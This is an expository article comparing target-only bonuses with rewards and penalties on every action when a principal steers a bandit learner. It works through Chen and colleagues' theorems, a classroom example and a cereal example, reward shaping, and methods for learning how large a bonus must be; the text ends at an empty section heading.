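# Rewarding only the best action versus setting rewards and penalties on every action when steering a learning agent

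## The setting and the two designs

Incentive design for learning agents studies how one party can steer the choices of another that is still finding out what its options are worth. The first party cannot choose for the agent, but it can change what the agent gets for each action by rewarding some actions, penalizing others, or both. Economists have long studied the case in which the agent already knows what each action is worth to it, as part of the principal-agent problem. *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2011) extends the problem to an agent whose opinions change with experience. Its examples include a teacher who wants a student to check his answers, a coach who wants an athlete to adopt a technique, and a marketer who wants a shopper to buy a particular brand.

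The teacher can give a gold star for checking and leave everything else alone, or she can give stars or take away marks for everything the student might do. The two methods can produce exactly the same behaviour in a simple enough student, but not in other students. Defining which students are simple enough takes some care.

### The learner and its choice rule

The *principal* sets the incentives, and the *learner* (economists say "agent") acts. The learner picks one action at a time and revises its estimates, or its policy, after seeing what it received. The *target action* is the one the principal wants the learner to pick, usually because the principal believes it is best.

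The usual model of the learner's situation is the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round the learner chooses an action from a fixed list and receives a reward, but learns nothing about the other actions. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the dilemma as a balance between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards so far and trying others that might give higher rewards later. The dilemma arises because the learner's own decisions determine which rewards it sees, a point central to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023).

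*Regret* measures what the dilemma costs. It is the learner's total shortfall against a stated benchmark, and the commonest benchmark is playing the best action every time. In the notation of Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, regret after T rounds is

T · μ(a*) − (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_T),

where μ(a*) is the average reward of the best action and ρₜ is the reward the learner received in round t. A *no-regret learner* is one whose regret per round goes to zero as the rounds increase. The name is a little generous, since the total can go on growing so long as it grows more slowly than T.

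The principal comes in with an *incentive vector*: a list of amounts Δ = (Δ₁, …, Δₙ), one for each action, which it adds to or takes from the learner's reward. Chen and colleagues let the learner see the list before choosing, and assume that it then picks the action i with the largest

vᵢ + Δᵢ,

where vᵢ is the learner's current belief about what action i is worth to it.

This rule allows for many kinds of learner, because the belief vᵢ may be any function of the learner's past experience with action i. It can be a plain average of past rewards, or an average with something added for actions the learner has hardly tried, which covers learners that explore on purpose. The model does exclude strategic behavior, so the learner never turns down a bonus now in the hope of a bigger one later. The principal sees which action the learner picks but not the beliefs behind the choice.

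Later models keep the rule but vary what the learner knows. Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, assume that the learner knows its own values exactly. Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, drop this assumption because, they argue, online shoppers rarely understand their own preferences over many products without trying them for a long time. Their learner picks the action with the highest total of its average reward so far and the incentive, though in one version it occasionally departs from this rule.

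Chen and colleagues treat an incentive as a contract, so the principal pays the bonus on an action only when the learner takes that action. The *realised payment* is the amount the principal actually pays, which may be much less than the sum of all the incentives offered. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, do not distinguish offers from payments and subtract the full sum from the principal's reward in every round.

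### Sign and scope

Rewarding only the target action differs from setting rewards and penalties on every action in two ways. One is *sign*, which is whether the principal may only reward or may also penalize. The other is *scope*, which is whether the incentive applies to one action or to many. Arguments about rewards and penalties tend to confuse the two. For example, the complaint that penalties are harsh is about sign. The complaint that designers should not meddle with actions they care little about is about scope, so it applies equally to a long list of small bonuses.

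Incentive designs can differ in which actions they cover and whether they allow penalties, which gives three designs. A *target-only bonus* is positive on the target action and zero on every other action. *General non-negative incentives* allow bonuses on several actions but no penalties. *Signed incentives* allow a bonus or penalty of any size on any action. Every target-only bonus is also a non-negative incentive scheme, and every non-negative scheme is also a signed one, so a principal who knew everything and could use signed incentives freely would never do worse than one limited to a target-only bonus. An argument for the target-only bonus therefore has to rely on something else, such as limits on what the principal knows or is allowed to do.

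The principal is often not allowed to charge the learner, a constraint called *limited liability*. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, build it into the standard model of a contract by requiring every payment to be non-negative, and they remark that this also rules out "trivial but unrealistic solutions". In the bandit setting, for example, a principal free to charge without limit could fine every action but the target so heavily that nothing else about the learner mattered.

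The published models make different choices here. Chen and colleagues allow bonuses on several actions and no penalties, and so do Liu and Ratliff. Dogan and colleagues let each incentive range upwards from the lowest average reward any action could have for the learner, which makes penalties available whenever that lowest reward is below zero. Scheid and colleagues narrow the scope to a single action. They give their reason in a short remark: the principal wants one prescribed action chosen, and for that purpose a bonus on one action is enough. The smallest sufficient bonus is the gap between the learner's favourite action and the target,

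(largest own value of any action) − (own value of the target),

plus a sliver to break the tie.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a fixed budget for each round, no other non-negative reward vector gets the agent to choose the target action sooner. Their model contains no penalties, so the proof doesn't settle whether adding them would help.

### An example with three actions

Suppose a learner has three actions: the target g, a neutral action n and a harmful action h. In the student example, these are checking his answers (g), handing the work in unchecked (n) and copying from a neighbour (h). The student values them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively, while the teacher values them at 1, 0.8 and −1. If the student is left alone and knows his own values, he copies. He has no regret in the technical sense, since copying is the action he values most.

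The student values h 0.3 more than g. A bonus of exactly 0.3 on g would leave him indifferent between the two, so suppose the teacher offers 0.4. Alternatively, she could offer nothing on g and penalize n and h by 0.4 each.

| Action | Student's own value | Teacher's value | Student's total with a bonus of 0.4 on g | Student's total with a penalty of 0.4 on n and h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g (target) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
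| n (neutral) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| h (harmful) | 0.7 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

He picks g either way. The margins agree too: g beats h by 0.1 and n by 0.3 in both columns. The penalty column is just the bonus column with 0.4 subtracted from every entry, and subtracting the same number from every action changes no comparison between them. In general the vectors Δ and Δ + c, with the same constant c added to every entry, produce the same winner, because

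(vᵢ + Δᵢ + c) − (vⱼ + Δⱼ + c) = (vᵢ + Δᵢ) − (vⱼ + Δⱼ)

for every pair of actions i and j.

The two designs also lead to the same choices after the first round. In this model, the learner's beliefs change only in response to the rewards of the actions it takes. If the learner makes the same choice in round one under both designs, it starts round two with the same beliefs and again makes the same choice.

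Dogan and colleagues encounter the same fact when their principal tries to infer the learner's values from its choices. Adding a constant to all the values doesn't change the choices, so the principal can recover only the differences between values. For example, no amount of observation would distinguish values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 from values of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The paper therefore fixes the first action's value at zero.

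Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) make a similar point in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* about contracts in which the principal pays by outcome because it cannot see the action. Raising every payment by the same amount leaves the set of best actions unchanged, though it may change which action the learner picks when two are exactly tied. In the classroom, the extra 0.1 in the bonus prevents this. Ai and colleagues need a perturbation argument, which they use to conclude that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts whose lowest payment is zero.

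Shifting a vector until its lowest entry is zero turns any set of penalties into a set of bonuses, so signed incentives cannot induce any choices that general non-negative incentives cannot. A bonus on the target alone is more limited. It can replace a penalty of 0.4 on both n and h, because that penalty treats n and h alike, but not a penalty of 0.4 on h alone, which is equivalent to a bonus of 0.4 on both g and n.

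The difference between the two designs matters when the incentive fails to get the learner to take the intended action and it takes a *fallback action* instead. With a bonus of only 0.2 on g, the student still copies, because copying is worth 0.7 to him and the next best action 0.6. With penalties of 0.2 on n and h, he still copies, now for 0.5 against 0.4. With a penalty of 0.4 on h alone, he hands the work in unchecked, which the teacher values at 0.8, compared with −1 for copying.

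### What the equivalence assumes

The claim that a target-only bonus is equivalent to the matching penalties assumes that payments are costless, the learner cannot leave, its estimates do not depend on the level of reward, there is only one state, and there is only one learner. The comparison between the designs depends on what happens when each assumption fails.

The teacher pays the 0.4 bonus every time it works, but she never has to carry out a penalty that works. Scheid and colleagues define the principal's utility as her reward minus what she pays, and measure her regret against the best she could do with the cheapest sufficient bonus. In the example, that benchmark is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 a round. Steering the student to n would yield 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so g remains the right target even after payment. A teacher who can get g with threats alone has a benchmark of at least 1, so regret figures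 for the two designs are hard to compare unless both use the same benchmark. Liu and Ratliff's benchmark also changes from round to round, because the cheapest sufficient bonus depends on the learner's running averages.

The principal's rewards and penalties do not apply to walking away, so its value stays the same when the values of the other actions shift. Suppose the student can drop the class and get 0.45 elsewhere. Under the bonus, checking his answers is worth 0.8 to him, so he stays. Under the penalties, it is worth 0.4, so he leaves. Dütting and colleagues account for this by giving the agent an action that costs him nothing. Since payments cannot be negative, he can always get at least zero. The model of Ai and colleagues does not separately require that the agent want to take part, which is one reason that shifting every action's value by the same amount does no harm to choices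 there.

Settings also differ in whether the learner keeps incentives separate from its value estimates. A learner that does so still estimates g at 0.4 while receiving an extra 0.4 for choosing it, and it goes back to h when the incentives stop. A learner that includes incentives in its estimates comes to value g at 0.8, and may keep choosing it after the incentives stop until new experience corrects the average. Chen and colleagues assume the first kind of learner and exclude those who "internalize" incentives. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies the second kind, citing evidence that customers who get discounts and coupons give higher ratings.

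Once incentives enter the estimates, the level of reward can matter. Suppose a learner starts with every estimate at zero, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and discovers incentives only by receiving them. If it tries n first under a bonus of 0.8 on g, it gets 0.5, which is above zero, so it never tries anything else. Under penalties of 0.8 on n and h, it gets −0.3 from n, moves on, and eventually finds g. The two incentive vectors differ only by a constant, but the learner finds g only under the penalties.

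The equivalence can also fail because of how the learner chooses actions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards to a task to guide learning, and reports a 2003 result by Wiewiora that certain kinds of shaping amount to giving the learner different starting estimates. Behaviour then matches only for choice rules that are unaffected by adding a constant to every action's value. Always picking the action with the largest value is such a rule, and so is picking it most of the time and a random action otherwise. A learner that chooses each action with probability proportional to its total behaves differently under the two designs. In the classroom example, it goes to g 40% of the time with the bonus (0.8 out of 2.0) and 50% of the time with the penalties (0.4 out of 0.8). Its choices are also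 less spread out under the penalties, so they have lower *policy entropy*, a measure that is near zero for a learner that nearly always does the same thing.

The example has a single state, so the learner faces the same choice next round whatever it does. In many other tasks, its actions affect what it faces next. For example, a maze task ends when the learner gets out. With a reward of −1 for each step, the learner should leave as quickly as it can, but with +1 for each step, it does best to wander forever. The two reward functions differ only by a constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the general point that reward functions that differ by a constant can have different sets of optimal policies when the learner's actions affect how soon a task ends.

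A safe counterpart of the constant shift does exist for tasks with many states. Bahrpeyma sets out the classic theorem, which Ng and colleagues published in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the learner moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Along any path the additions cancel in pairs. Given a suitable condition at the end of the task, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Each action's value in a state therefore drops by the same Φ(s), and the comparisons stand. This is the classroom argument repeated state by state. Practice is less tidy. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential, an irrelevant change in the idealised theory, measurably improved results in deep reinforcement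 learning, where a neural network does the estimating.

When several learners share a game, adding the same constant to the rewards for all of one player's actions still doesn't change how those actions compare. But the gap that an incentive has to close is no longer fixed, because g's value to one learner depends on what the others do. If copying benefits a student only while some classmate does the work, each student who switches to honest work changes the bonus that the next one needs. The standard of success also changes, and Bahrpeyma notes that the relevant guarantee is now that shaping preserves the game's equilibria, the combinations of choices in which no learner gains by changing only its own choice.

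## When rewarding the target action alone is the best policy

The best theoretical case for the target-only bonus comes from Chen and colleagues, and from an undergraduate thesis on the same model by Jerry Kung, one of the five coauthors. In this model, the principal sees the learner's choices but knows nothing about its beliefs, its rewards or how it learns. Chen and colleagues compare her with a principal who knows in advance everything the learner will believe. In three of the four versions of the problem they study, she can do exactly as well by putting her whole budget on the target and waiting.

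We can picture each action as a stack of cards, with the top card showing what the learner currently thinks the action is worth. In each round the learner adds the bonuses to the top cards, takes the action with the largest total (ties go to the target), and turns over the top card of that stack. The numbers in a stack may rise, fall (as when a child tires of a new toy) or jump about. The principal's bonuses affect only which stack the learner turns next, not the order of the cards within a stack.

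This picture depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that bonuses never enter the learner's beliefs. In the model of Chakraborty and colleagues they do, and the bias grows with the payment. The second is that experience with one action teaches the learner nothing about the others. Kung points out that this assumption often fails, since someone who tries a chocolate doughnut also learns something about the chocolate doughnut with sprinkles.

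### The threshold lemma

Suppose first that the principal has a budget B for each round. Every bonus must lie between 0 and B, and any money she doesn't spend that round is lost. Since she pays only for the action the learner takes, she could offer B on every action. Offering a bonus on a rival action therefore doesn't reduce what she can offer on the target, so saving money can't be the reason to avoid it.

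The learner will take the target for the first time only when a bonus of B can close the gap to every rival. That means every rival must be worth no more than

T = (the target's starting value) + B.

Let T be the threshold, and for each rival action i, let kᵢ be the number of times the learner has to take i before its value first falls to T or below. If the value starts at or below T, kᵢ is zero. If it never falls that far, no bonus within the budget will ever make the learner choose the target action, and every policy fails equally.

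The threshold lemma applies when the principal puts no bonus on any rival. Until all the rivals are at or below T, the learner takes each rival i at most kᵢ times, and at the moment they all are, it has taken each one exactly kᵢ times.

1. Suppose the learner has already taken rival i kᵢ times, so i is now worth T or less, while some other rival j is still worth more than T.
2. Neither i nor j carries a bonus, so the learner strictly prefers j to i. Whatever it takes this round, it won't take i.
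3. The value of i therefore stays where it is until every rival is at or below T, which gives the first half of the lemma.
4. When that moment comes, the learner must have taken each rival at least kᵢ times, because kᵢ is the first point at which the rival falls that far. By the first half it has taken none of them more often than that.

Theorem 1 follows by counting. Let K be the sum of all the kᵢ. Under any non-negative incentives, the learner must spend at least K rounds on the rivals, so it can't take the target before round K + 1. The policy that Chen and colleagues call "only provide to target" (OPT) offers B on the target in every round and nothing on anything else. As long as some rival is above T, that rival beats the target even with the full bonus, so the learner takes a rival. By the lemma, this happens in at most K rounds. The learner therefore takes the target in round K + 1,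 which is the earliest that even a principal who knew every card in every stack could achieve.

### Why a bonus on a rival doesn't help

Rewarding the learner for trying a rival action it overvalues doesn't help it move on sooner, because it will try that action anyway. It chooses a rival above the threshold over the target until the rival disappoints it, and the number of tries this takes is fixed by the rival's stack. A bonus can bring one disappointment forward only by delaying another.

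In an example from Kung's thesis, Alice, a shopper who is new in town, chooses among three cereals. The table gives what she thinks each is worth, depending on how often she has bought it.

| Times bought so far | Apple Loops | Berry Bites | Choco Flakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| One | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Two | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Three | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Four | 10 | 1 | 6 |

With no coupons, Alice starts with Berry Bites, dislikes it, and switches to Apple Loops. After her third box of Apple Loops, she is convinced that the cereal is worth 10, and she never buys anything else.

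The makers of Choco Flakes can offer a coupon worth 1 on each visit. The threshold is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. Alice must buy Apple Loops twice and Berry Bites once for both to fall below it, so K is 3. If the coupon is on Choco Flakes every time, she buys Berry Bites, then Apple Loops twice, then Choco Flakes from her fourth visit on.

Suppose instead that the company had put its first coupon on Apple Loops to get that disappointment over with. Apple Loops would then tie with Berry Bites at 5. If the tie went to Apple Loops, Alice would buy it on her first two visits and Berry Bites on her third. She would still first buy Choco Flakes on her fourth.

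A coupon on a rival can also do lasting harm. By the fourth visit, Apple Loops is down to 3, which is below the threshold. If the company puts coupons on all three cereals that day, the totals are 4 for Apple Loops, 3 for Berry Bites and 3.5 for Choco Flakes. Alice buys a third box of Apple Loops and decides that it is worth 10, after which the company can't win her back. Equal coupons don't change which cereal has the highest total, so she buys what she would have bought without them.

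Chen and colleagues compare their result with a 2010 result by Peter Stone and Sarit Kraus, whose model has a teacher who can't reward the learner but can take actions while the learner watches the results. It is never optimal for the teacher to demonstrate the worst action, because demonstrating sacrifices reward and the learner will discover how bad the action is without help. However, Stone and Kraus's teacher wants the same thing as the learner and knows what the actions are worth, whereas the principal in Chen and colleagues' model may want something quite different and knows nothing about the actions' worth.

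### Getting the target many times

A single bonus can sometimes be enough to steer the learner to the target permanently. Suppose the target is worth 2, its one rival is worth 3, and either action rises to 10 once the learner has tried it. The principal has a budget of 2 per round. If she puts the bonus on the target in the first round, it beats the rival by 4 to 3, rises to 10, and needs no further bonus. If she does nothing in the first round, the learner takes the rival, which rises to 10, and the target with its bonus is then worth only 4, too little to beat it.

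Usually, though, the principal has to keep paying, and she wants as many selections as possible in a fixed number of rounds, R. Theorem 1 doesn't show which policy is best for this. The target-only policy gets the first selection as early as possible, but a slower policy might leave the rivals in a state from which the second selection comes sooner.

Chen and colleagues rule this out by choosing a stricter threshold. Suppose the principal wants m selections of the target, and let w be the target's lowest value across those selections. When the learner selects the target at value w, every rival must be worth w + B or less. Now count the kᵢ against this threshold. Any policy needs at least K rounds on the rivals and m on the target, or K + m in all. Under the target-only policy, the learner spends at most K rounds on the rivals, again by the lemma. Once every rival is at or below w + B, the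 learner takes the target in every round until it has taken it m times. This proves Theorem 2, which states that the target-only policy reaches m selections in the fewest possible rounds for every m, so no other policy can fit more selections into R rounds.

The policy doesn't depend on m, R, or anything about the learner, so the principal has no reason to study the learner. In other work, the principal puts much effort into doing so because it cares about what it pays. Scheid and colleagues have their principal search for the smallest bonus that works, and Liu and Ratliff's principal occasionally even pays for actions it has already ruled out, to keep its estimates of the necessary bonus accurate.

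The principal in Theorems 1 and 2 places no value on unspent money, which is the most questionable part of the setup. In the example with values of 2 and 3, a single payment of 1 would be enough, since ties go to the target. The target-only policy pays 2 in every round, or 200 over a hundred rounds, and is optimal only because the principal gains nothing by saving money.

### One budget for all the rounds

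Now suppose the principal has a single budget B for all the rounds together. If she wants the learner to choose the target only once, offering all of B on the target alone is still the best policy (Theorem 3). The offer uses none of the budget until the learner accepts it, and by then she has what she wanted.

A principal who wants the learner to choose the target repeatedly has to decide how much to offer and when. This is hard if she can't see the learner's values, as two cases with a budget of 1 show. In the first, the target is always worth 1 to the learner, and the rival is worth 2 until the learner tries it and 10 from then on. Only offering the whole budget immediately works, and it gets one selection. In the second, the target is still always worth 1, but the rival is always worth 1.01. Offering the whole budget at once again gets one selection, but offers of 0.01 would get a hundred.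 Since she can't tell which case she is in, offering everything may get her a hundredth of what was possible, and offering less may get her nothing.

A principal who could see the current values would handle both cases by offering the exact gap. Theorem 4 shows that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible number of selections, even if it sees the current values and chooses offers at random.

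In the proof, the target's value stays at 0, so the reward needed to get the learner to select it once equals the rival's value. This reward starts at 1 and falls a hundredfold each time the learner takes the rival, to 0.01, then 0.0001, and so on. After some number of falls that the principal can't foresee, it jumps to 2, which is more than she has, and stays there. At each level, she must choose between rewarding the target now and saving her budget for a lower level that may never come.

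Suppose she wants to be sure of at least a tenth of the best possible total. If the current price turns out to be the last good one, the best plan was to save everything for it. Whatever she bought earlier hardly counts, because it cost at least a hundred times as much. So she needs to spend at least 1% of her budget at this price, on average over her random choices (the true figure is higher, but 1% is enough for the argument). Any price might be the last good one, so she must do the same at every price. After more than a hundred prices she would have spent more than her budget, which is impossible. The same argument works for any fraction if the price falls steeply enough.

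Kung finds this result reassuring because no policy beats the target-only policy in the worst case. That seems too generous to me. Worst cases aren't all that matter, and when the rival is always worth 1.01, offering the whole budget at once is plainly a bad plan.

Theorem 4 also gives no reason to put bonuses on other actions. The only difficulty is deciding when to reward the target action, and by how much.

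At the other extreme, the principal knows every card in every stack. Chen and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that she can then efficiently compute the best plan, which they call "only provide to target when cheap", and that it still never puts a bonus on a rival. If she wants the target selected m times in R rounds, the learner can spend the other R − m rounds on rivals. She simulates the learner choosing among the rivals alone for that many rounds and finds the step at which the best rival's value is lowest. In the real run she offers nothing until the rivals reach that step, then offers exactly the difference between that lowest value and the target's value for as long as her money lasts. She repeats the calculation for different values of m to find the largest one that works.

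A variant of the cereal example shows how much this can matter. Choco Flakes are now worth 7, 5, 2 and 3 to Alice on the first four purchases and 1 on every later one, and the company has 10 to spend over 20 visits. If it offers all 10 at once, it wastes the money on a box that Alice would have bought anyway. She buys a second box, switches to the other cereals, and never returns to Choco Flakes. Under the "when cheap" plan, the company lets her buy those two boxes without a reward, then waits while she buys one box of Berry Bites and two of Apple Loops. The best rival is then worth 3, the lowest it will ever be. The company pays 1 for the third box of Choco Flakes, nothing for the fourth, and 2 for each of the next four. Alice buys eight boxes instead of two, and the company spends 9 in total.

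### When the principal knows the odds

Most real principals are somewhere between these extremes. Chen and colleagues work out one such case, in which a new product competes with an established one over two rounds. The learner values the established product at 1. Its opinion of the new one starts as a random draw r₀, uniform between 0 and 1, as if it had been given a free sample. If it takes the new product, it receives another such draw r₁, and its opinion becomes the average of the two. The principal knows this setup but sees only which product the learner takes. She has a budget of 1 and wants the learner to choose the new product as often as possible.

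Let α be the bonus she offers in the first round. If the learner refuses, she still has her full budget of 1, and offering all of it in the second round is certain to succeed. She therefore always gets at least one selection, and α affects only her chance of getting two. To get two, she needs the learner to accept the first offer, which requires r₀ ≥ 1 − α, and then to accept the remaining 1 − α in the second round, which requires the average of r₀ and r₁ to be at least α.

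For α between 1/3 and 1/2, the chance of both is

α − (3α − 1)²/2.

The first term is the chance that the learner accepts the first offer. The second term is the chance that it accepts the first offer but refuses the second, which is the area of a small triangle in the plot of r₀ against r₁. The expression is largest when 3α − 1 = 1/3, so the best first bonus is 4/9. Offers outside this range do worse.

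A first bonus of 4/9 does better than an even split because it attracts only learners who already think fairly well of the product, and it leaves more money for the second round. With a first bonus of 1/2, the learner accepts half the time, and then accepts again with probability 3/4. With 4/9, it accepts slightly less often, but then accepts again with probability 7/8. The expected number of selections rises from 1.375 to about 1.389, which is a very small gain. In a simulation with three rounds, the best first bonus was about 0.37, followed by 0.27 if the learner accepts and 0.54 if it refuses. Here, unlike in Theorems 1 and 2, the principal gains by drawing conclusions from what the learner does.

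Kung's thesis extends this with simulations in which the principal has no budget and her score is a fixed value for each selection of the target, minus what she pays. Each of the two actions gives either a high or a low reward, and the learner chooses based on its average reward from each. The principal knows the reward probabilities but never sees the rewards, so she tracks what the learner might believe and eliminates the possibilities its choices rule out. A myopic principal picks the bonus with the best expected return for the current round, while more patient ones look two or three rounds ahead. Kung ran each of them for 12 rounds on the same 100 simulated learners. The table gives average scores when each selection of the target is worth 0.5.

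| Setting | No incentives | Myopic | Looking three rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions equally good on average | 3.18 | 3.53 | 3.83 |
| Rival better by 0.5 on average | 0.775 | 0.895 | 1.303 |
| Rival better by 0.7 on average | 0.180 | 0.249 | 0.579 |

Looking ahead helps little when the actions are equally good, but it helps a lot when the target action is worse than the others. In the middle setting, the myopic principal does at least as well as the patient principals for three rounds and then falls behind. After the eighth round, she pays about 50% more per round than they do. Looking three rounds ahead sometimes scored below looking two rounds ahead, but small differences between the patient principals mean little with only 100 learners.

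No principal in these simulations put a bonus on the rival, although the patient ones were free to. Kung proves that doing so never benefits the myopic principal and conjectures that it never benefits the others in this setting. He couldn't prove the conjecture because a bonus on the rival might reveal enough about the learner's beliefs to be worthwhile. The simulations are weak evidence on the broader question because they include only one rival, so a bonus can't change the order among rivals.

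### A learner that sometimes chooses at random

The order of the rival actions can matter when the learner sometimes chooses at random. The threshold lemma depends on the learner not choosing a rival action once it has fallen below the threshold, but a learner choosing at random may still choose one. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote, with three actions and a budget of 2 per round.

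| Action | Never taken | Taken once | Taken twice or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold is 3. The learner will deliberately take the target only if it has taken action 2 exactly once and action 3 at least once. If it takes action 2 a second time, that action goes back to 5 and stays there.

Under the target-only policy, the learner takes action 2 first, then action 3, then the target. This leaves action 2 fragile from the second round on, when a single random choice of it ruins the outcome. The principal does better by putting her first bonus on action 3, which then beats action 2 by 6 to 5, so the learner takes it first. From the second round on, she offers the bonus on the target. The learner takes action 2 in the second round and the target in the third, so action 2 is fragile for one fewer round.

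The gain persists as random choices become rare. If the learner picks one of the three actions at random with a small probability ε in each round, the chance of a fatal slip in a fragile round is ε/3. After a slip, only another random choice can produce the target, which takes 3/ε rounds on average. Each fragile round before the first success therefore adds about one round to the expected wait, however small ε is. The target-only policy has two fragile rounds and an expected wait of about five rounds, while the alternative has one fragile round and an expected wait of about four.

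But to use this trick, the principal has to know that action 2 would recover on a second try and that action 3 would not. If she subsidised the wrong rival, she could easily make things worse. The counterexample shows that the target-only policy is no longer always optimal, but it doesn't give an uninformed principal a better one.

### What penalties would add

These theorems compare bonuses with other bonuses, so they don't show that a target-only bonus is as good as a bonus combined with penalties. The target-only bonus is worse if the penalties are added while the bonus budget stays the same.

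Suppose the principal may also impose a penalty of up to B on any rival. With a bonus of B on the target and a penalty of B on every rival, the learner takes the target as soon as

(target's value) + B ≥ (rival's value) − B

for every rival. The highest rival value that the principal can overcome rises from the target's value plus B to the target's value plus 2B. Rivals need no more tries to fall to a higher threshold, and often need fewer, so the target never comes later and often comes sooner.

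In the original cereal example, a surcharge of 1 on the two rivals raises the threshold from 3.5 to 4.5. Apple Loops starts below that, and Berry Bites falls below it after one purchase, so Alice buys Choco Flakes on her second visit instead of her fourth. Penalties can also make steering succeed where a bonus alone fails. In the earlier two-action example, either action's value rises to 10 once tried. If the rival starts at 5 instead of 3, a bonus of 2 raises the target only to 4, so the learner picks the rival and never leaves it. Adding a penalty of 2 lowers the rival to 3, so the learner picks the target in the first round and its value rises to 10.

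The advantage, though, comes from the size of the gap between the target and its rivals, not from penalties as such. A bonus of B on the target and a penalty of B on every rival differ only by a constant from a bonus of 2B on the target alone, so the two produce the same choices. The threshold lemma still applies because an equal penalty on every rival leaves their order unchanged, so no other mix of bonuses and penalties within these limits gets the learner to the target sooner. Penalising only the worst rival can't beat penalising them all, since the learner must still come to prefer the target to each of the others.

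## What the principal must know or learn under each design

"Only provide to target" requires no knowledge of the learner, but it can waste money. A principal who wants to keep what she doesn't spend has to know the smallest bonus that works, which depends on values she can't see.

### Finding the price of one action

Scheid and colleagues reduce the problem to one unknown number per action, the smallest bonus needed to make the learner willing to choose it. The learner's own values for the actions are fixed and lie between 0 and 1. The principal knows neither those values nor what each action is worth to her, and her rewards vary from round to round.

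The teacher can find each gap by binary search. Suppose she wants to know how much she must offer the student to check his answers (g), and the true gap is 0.3. She offers 0.5 and he accepts, so the gap is at most 0.5. She offers 0.25 and he copies, so it is at least 0.25. He then accepts 0.375 and 0.3125 and turns down 0.28125. After five offers, she knows that the gap is between 0.28125 and 0.3125.

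Each offer halves the range, so log₂ T offers narrow it to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. The principal then adds 1/T to the top of the range to avoid ties. She overpays by at most 2/T per round, or at most 2 over the whole run. With five actions and 10,000 rounds, the search takes 14 rounds per action, or 70 in all.

For the remaining rounds, she runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on her own rewards, with each action's bonus already subtracted. If action i is worth wᵢ to her and vᵢ to the learner, she earns

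wᵢ − (largest v − vᵢ) = (wᵢ + vᵢ) − largest v

per round from it. The last term is the same for every action, so the best target is the action with the largest *joint value*, wᵢ + vᵢ. In the classroom, the joint values are 1.4 for g, 1.3 for handing the work in unchecked (n) and −0.3 for copying (h).

With N actions and T rounds, the principal's regret is on the order of √(NT log T), plus regret from the search that grows only as N log T. Even a principal who knew every gap would have to learn which action was best for her, so the usual lower bounds for bandit problems would still apply. Not knowing the learner's preferences therefore adds very little regret in this model. In a simulation with five actions and 10,000 rounds, regret averaged over 100 runs was nearly the same as for a principal who knew the gaps from the start.

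Binary search doesn't account for the cost of a refusal, which matters when the relationship is short. In *Incentive Decision Processes*, Reddi and Brunskill (2012) assume the principal has a probability for each possible gap and chooses the offers that minimise her expected total cost. One of their examples is a landlord who pays for a tenant's heating and offers money for a lower thermostat setting. Suppose the tenant's usual setting costs the landlord 10 a day more than the lower one, and the tenant's price is either 1 or 2 a day, with equal probability. Compared with offering 2 from the start, offering 1 first saves the landlord 1 every day if the tenant accepts, but loses her 8 on the first day if the tenant refuses. Offering 1 first is therefore worthwhile only if the arrangement lasts more than eight days.

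This kind of planning is usually intractable when one party's preferences are hidden. Here, though, each answer can only raise the bottom or lower the top of the range of possible gaps. With 20 possible bonus sizes, there are at most 210 ranges, so a computer can easily find the exact best plan. This result applies when there is a single alternative to the tenant's usual behaviour. For several alternatives, Reddi and Brunskill offer an approximation and prove limits on its error.

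An earlier method uses incentives on every action. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, have the principal explore by drawing a random incentive for each action at once. If the learner then picks action i, she knows that

vᵢ + Δᵢ ≥ vⱼ + Δⱼ

for every other action j, so one choice gives her as many inequalities as there are rivals. She keeps only the lists of values that satisfy every inequality so far. In the other rounds, she takes one of those lists, works out which action looks best for her, and offers a bonus on that action alone, with a safety margin. She needs the full vector only for learning, and steers with a target-only bonus.

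The principal's regret grows as √(T log T), but with constants that grow exponentially with the number of actions. A random draw of incentives can expose a wrong estimate of the gap between two actions only if it makes them the agent's top two choices, which becomes less likely with each extra action. Scheid and colleagues ran this method in their five-action simulation, using the exploration setting that worked best. It made about 2,000 random draws in 10,000 rounds, compared with 70 rounds of binary search, and its regret was clearly higher. However, the experiment compares carefully chosen offers with random ones, so it doesn't show that incentives on every action are a worse way to learn.

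### A learner whose values keep moving

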